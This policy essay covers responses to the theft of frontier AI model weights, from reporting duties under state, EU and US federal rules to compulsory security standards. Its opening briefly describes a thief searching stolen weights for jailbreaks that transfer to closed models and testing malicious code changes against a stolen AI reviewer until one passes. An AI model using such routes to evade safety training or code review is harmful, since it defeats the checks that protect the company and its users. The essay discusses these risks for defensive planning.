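A thief with the weights can search in private for inputs that defeat the model's safety training. Researchers showed in 2023 that such inputs, when found on freely available models, sometimes work on closed ones too. The company should therefore expect new attacks on the version it still offers to customers, and rely more on separate filters that the thief does not have. If the stolen model also reviews the company's code changes, as a Claude model does at Anthropic, the intruder could test malicious changes on the copy until one passed. The company should switch the reviewer to a different model and have people recheck recent changes.

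The company also knows better than anyone what the stolen model can do without safeguards. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use its own copy to find the same flaws and help the software's makers fix them before the thief exploits them. This works best in the first weeks, while the thief is still setting the model up. The company could also give vetted defenders more access to the model, since restricting access no longer keeps it from the most dangerous user.

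Releasing a better model sooner would not make the stolen one less dangerous. It would also mean rushing the new model's safety tests and storing its weights on a network that an intruder had recently stolen from.

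## Who must be told, and what governments can do

If a worm copied a developer's model weights and nobody was harmed, neither of the two US state laws written for frontier AI companies would require a report. European rules and stock market rules cover more incidents, and an unfinished US federal rule may too.

### Who has to report what

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The RAISE Act has closely followed the California law since the amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

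In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The article sets no deadline in days, but a code of practice, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does. Companies may follow the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

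CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and CISA is writing the rule that will put it into effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a separate rule for listed companies, which has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 | Does a theft of weights count if nobody is hurt? |
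|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Access to, modification of or theft of weights that results in death or injury, and three other kinds of incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
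| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days after the company learns its model was involved | The same | Voluntary | Yes |
| CIRCIA (US) | A serious cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it happened | CISA | Not final; reports are voluntary | Probably, if the rule covers the developer |
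| SEC rule (US) | A cyber incident that a listed company finds material, meaning important to investors | Four business days after that finding | The public, through a filing called Form 8-K | In force as of February 2026; a petition seeks its repeal | Yes, if material |

The CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had already missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The law firm Covington (2026) says the rule covers a broad range of companies in 16 sectors. Information technology is one of them, so a large AI developer could well fall under the rule. However, many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope.

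Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that, under the SEC's rule, the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The company must update the filing as it learns more. Losing the weights of its best model would almost certainly be material for Anthropic, which has little else to sell. Materiality might be harder to judge for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

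Suppose all of these rules are in force and the fictional developer is now a listed company that has signed the EU code. On a Monday morning, it first finds good evidence that an intruder copied its best model. On Tuesday, it decides that the theft is material. It has to tell CISA by Thursday morning, the AI Office by Saturday and investors by the following Monday, but it doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York.

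### Why a quiet theft falls outside the state laws

The New York State Senate's earlier text of the state's law made theft of weights a reportable safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too vague and negotiated changes to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the final version, theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

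The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. It applies to a "critical safety incident" that puts lives at imminent risk, and a theft doesn't count as one until it has hurt somebody. If a government stole a model that could help design biological weapons, the developer could see the danger and still have no duty to report the theft. The duty might arise after an attack a year later, but only if the developer could connect the attack to the stolen model, which the thief would be running in secret.

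Both laws also count harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in lost property when a frontier model commits a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. So a developer might have to report a theft by a worm that carried a frontier model, but not the same theft by an ordinary worm. The property can be intangible, but a court would have to decide whether a company has "lost" weights it still has a copy of.

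A developer can bind itself to do more. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. If a company promised in its framework to report every theft of weights, failing to report one would violate SB 53.

The EU code defines exfiltration as access to weights or their transfer out of secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day reporting period. However, the AI Act's definitions override the code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property. A company could argue that a theft of weights with no visible damage has none of these results. Relying on that argument would be unwise, since reporting carries little risk. act legal's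 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### What a government can add

A government can tip a company off to an intrusion and help investigate it. It may have samples of the same malware from other victims, or intercepted messages between the operators, that show how long the intruder has been in the company's network or which systems to search first.

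Governments can also remove malware from computers that the victim doesn't own. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had, with a court's permission, deleted a version of the malware PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. The department linked the malware to hackers backed by China. This version spread on USB drives and had a built-in self-delete command, which the FBI used to remove it. If a worm escaped from an AI developer to its customers, the company could only ask them to clean their machines.

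CISA can warn other developers without naming the victim. In November 2026 it released a new reporting form with a standard vocabulary for describing attacks, so that analysts can match incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. Companies that report voluntarily can ask for their submissions to be protected from public release. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that industry associations want Congress to renew the 2015 law on sharing threat information for another ten years. The law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share such information.

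It is uncertain how much help would arrive in the first few days. In September, CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The attacker could also see the report. The *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China got into sensitive FBI and CIA networks. If that is true, a developer that suspects the same hackers should make its first report by phone or in person, and leave out its plans for removing them.

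Attribution and sanctions come too late to help with the clean-up. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds campaign in April 2021, four months after FireEye exposed it, and sanctioned six Russian technology companies the same day. Hackers from the same service broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023, so the sanctions evidently did not deter the service for long.

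Sanctions might work better against a company that sold access to a stolen model than against an intelligence agency that used it in secret. The company would need customers, chips and banks, so it would have much more to lose. A forensic watermark in the weights could prove that the model was stolen.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. It originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

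By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these deadlines refers to intruders, stolen weights or reporting a break-in. The controls are supposed to monitor "key areas" that nobody has fully defined yet, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Semafor. If the definition includes network security, the accord could be useful, because an auditor with access to internal systems could settle disputes like the one over the outside security reviews reported in December. If the definition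 covers only how models behave, a company could meet every deadline without becoming any harder to break into.

The auditors would also need protection, because a thorough security audit lists a company's weaknesses, and a state might find it easier to steal that list from the auditor than from the company. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

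### Warning others without alerting the intruder

Early disclosure helps other victims look for the same intruder, but it also alerts the intruder, perhaps before the company is ready to remove them. The company can avoid much of this conflict by privately warning a few people first.

The numbers in this rough calculation are invented. A developer finds a state's worm and needs a week to prepare to remove it. Four other developers each have a 10 percent chance of having the same worm, and a warning now would save each infected one $250 million on average. The expected value of the warning is therefore $100 million. If the intruder learns of the discovery during that week, the first developer can expect $150 million of extra damage.

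| | Value to other developers | Expected cost to the victim | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement now | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| Private warning, with a 10% chance of a leak | $100 million | $15 million | +$85 million |
| Silence for a week | None | None | None |

With these numbers, a private warning is worthwhile unless the chance of a leak exceeds about two-thirds. But the victim pays the whole $15 million, and only its competitors benefit. A company that considered only its own interests would keep quiet, and concerns about liability and its share price would give it more reason to. This is the best argument for making confidential reports compulsory.

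The answer changes for a worm that spreads through public software packages, like Mini Shai-Hulud. It has thousands of possible victims and nobody has a list of them, so only a public warning can reach them. The company should publish one immediately, even if it doesn't know who is responsible. Hugging Face did this in July 2026.

The SEC's rule is harder to combine with a private warning, because the filing is public and may be due before the attacker has been removed. The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, initially for up to 30 days. A listed developer that suspects a state is responsible should request a delay as soon as it thinks the theft may be material.

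Banking groups object to the rule more broadly. In a letter described by ICBA, which represents community banks, they argue that the SEC's disclosure requirements give attackers a roadmap by revealing operational details. The rule does not require companies to publish technical details that would hinder their response, so the objection is stronger for a filing's timing than for its contents. Even a vague filing is enough to warn an intruder who doesn't know they have been detected.

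### The case for compulsory security standards

Neither state law specifies how secure a developer must be. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could comply by publishing an honest account of weak security. The EU's AI Act does require "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, but "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways.

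The code of practice is a little more specific. It defines "non-state external threats" almost exactly as RAND defines OC3, but its glossary has no equivalent definition for states.

The main argument for compulsory standards is that a developer suffers only part of the harm when its model is stolen. If the stolen model helps somebody attack a hospital or a power grid, most of the harm falls on people who never did business with the company. A developer that spends only enough to protect its own profits will therefore spend too little on security. Competition makes this worse, since a company that tightens its security when its rivals do not may lose its lead.

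There are also good arguments against them:

- **Nobody knows how to comply with the strictest standard.** SL5 is still a draft, and no company has shown that it can train and sell models under it.
- **Written rules age quickly.** NIST dropped detailed instructions from its incident guide for this reason. A company that has to satisfy an outdated checklist has less time for the attacks it actually faces.
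- **Shared rules can produce shared weaknesses.** If every developer installs the same controls, one way around them works everywhere.
- **The rules would bind only some developers.** An American law would slow American companies, possibly to the benefit of the state they are trying to keep out. It would also achieve little for a model that is no better than one anyone can download.

It is also unclear who would write the rules. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that New York passed the RAISE Act despite a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has the expertise but is short of staff.

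The first objection rules out requiring SL5 now, but it doesn't apply to SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and which the leading companies have reportedly almost reached. A law could set SL3 as the minimum for any model more capable than those freely available, and raise the level once somebody has shown that a higher one is workable. To avoid the checklist problem, the law could require a test in which a skilled team tries to copy a dummy weights file, and measure how far they get before anyone notices. SL3 would not keep out a determined state, but it would force the state to use better people and tools.

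A duty to report stolen weights needs none of this preparation. California and New York could create one by deleting the condition about death or injury from a single clause, and only developers whose weights were stolen would have to file a report.
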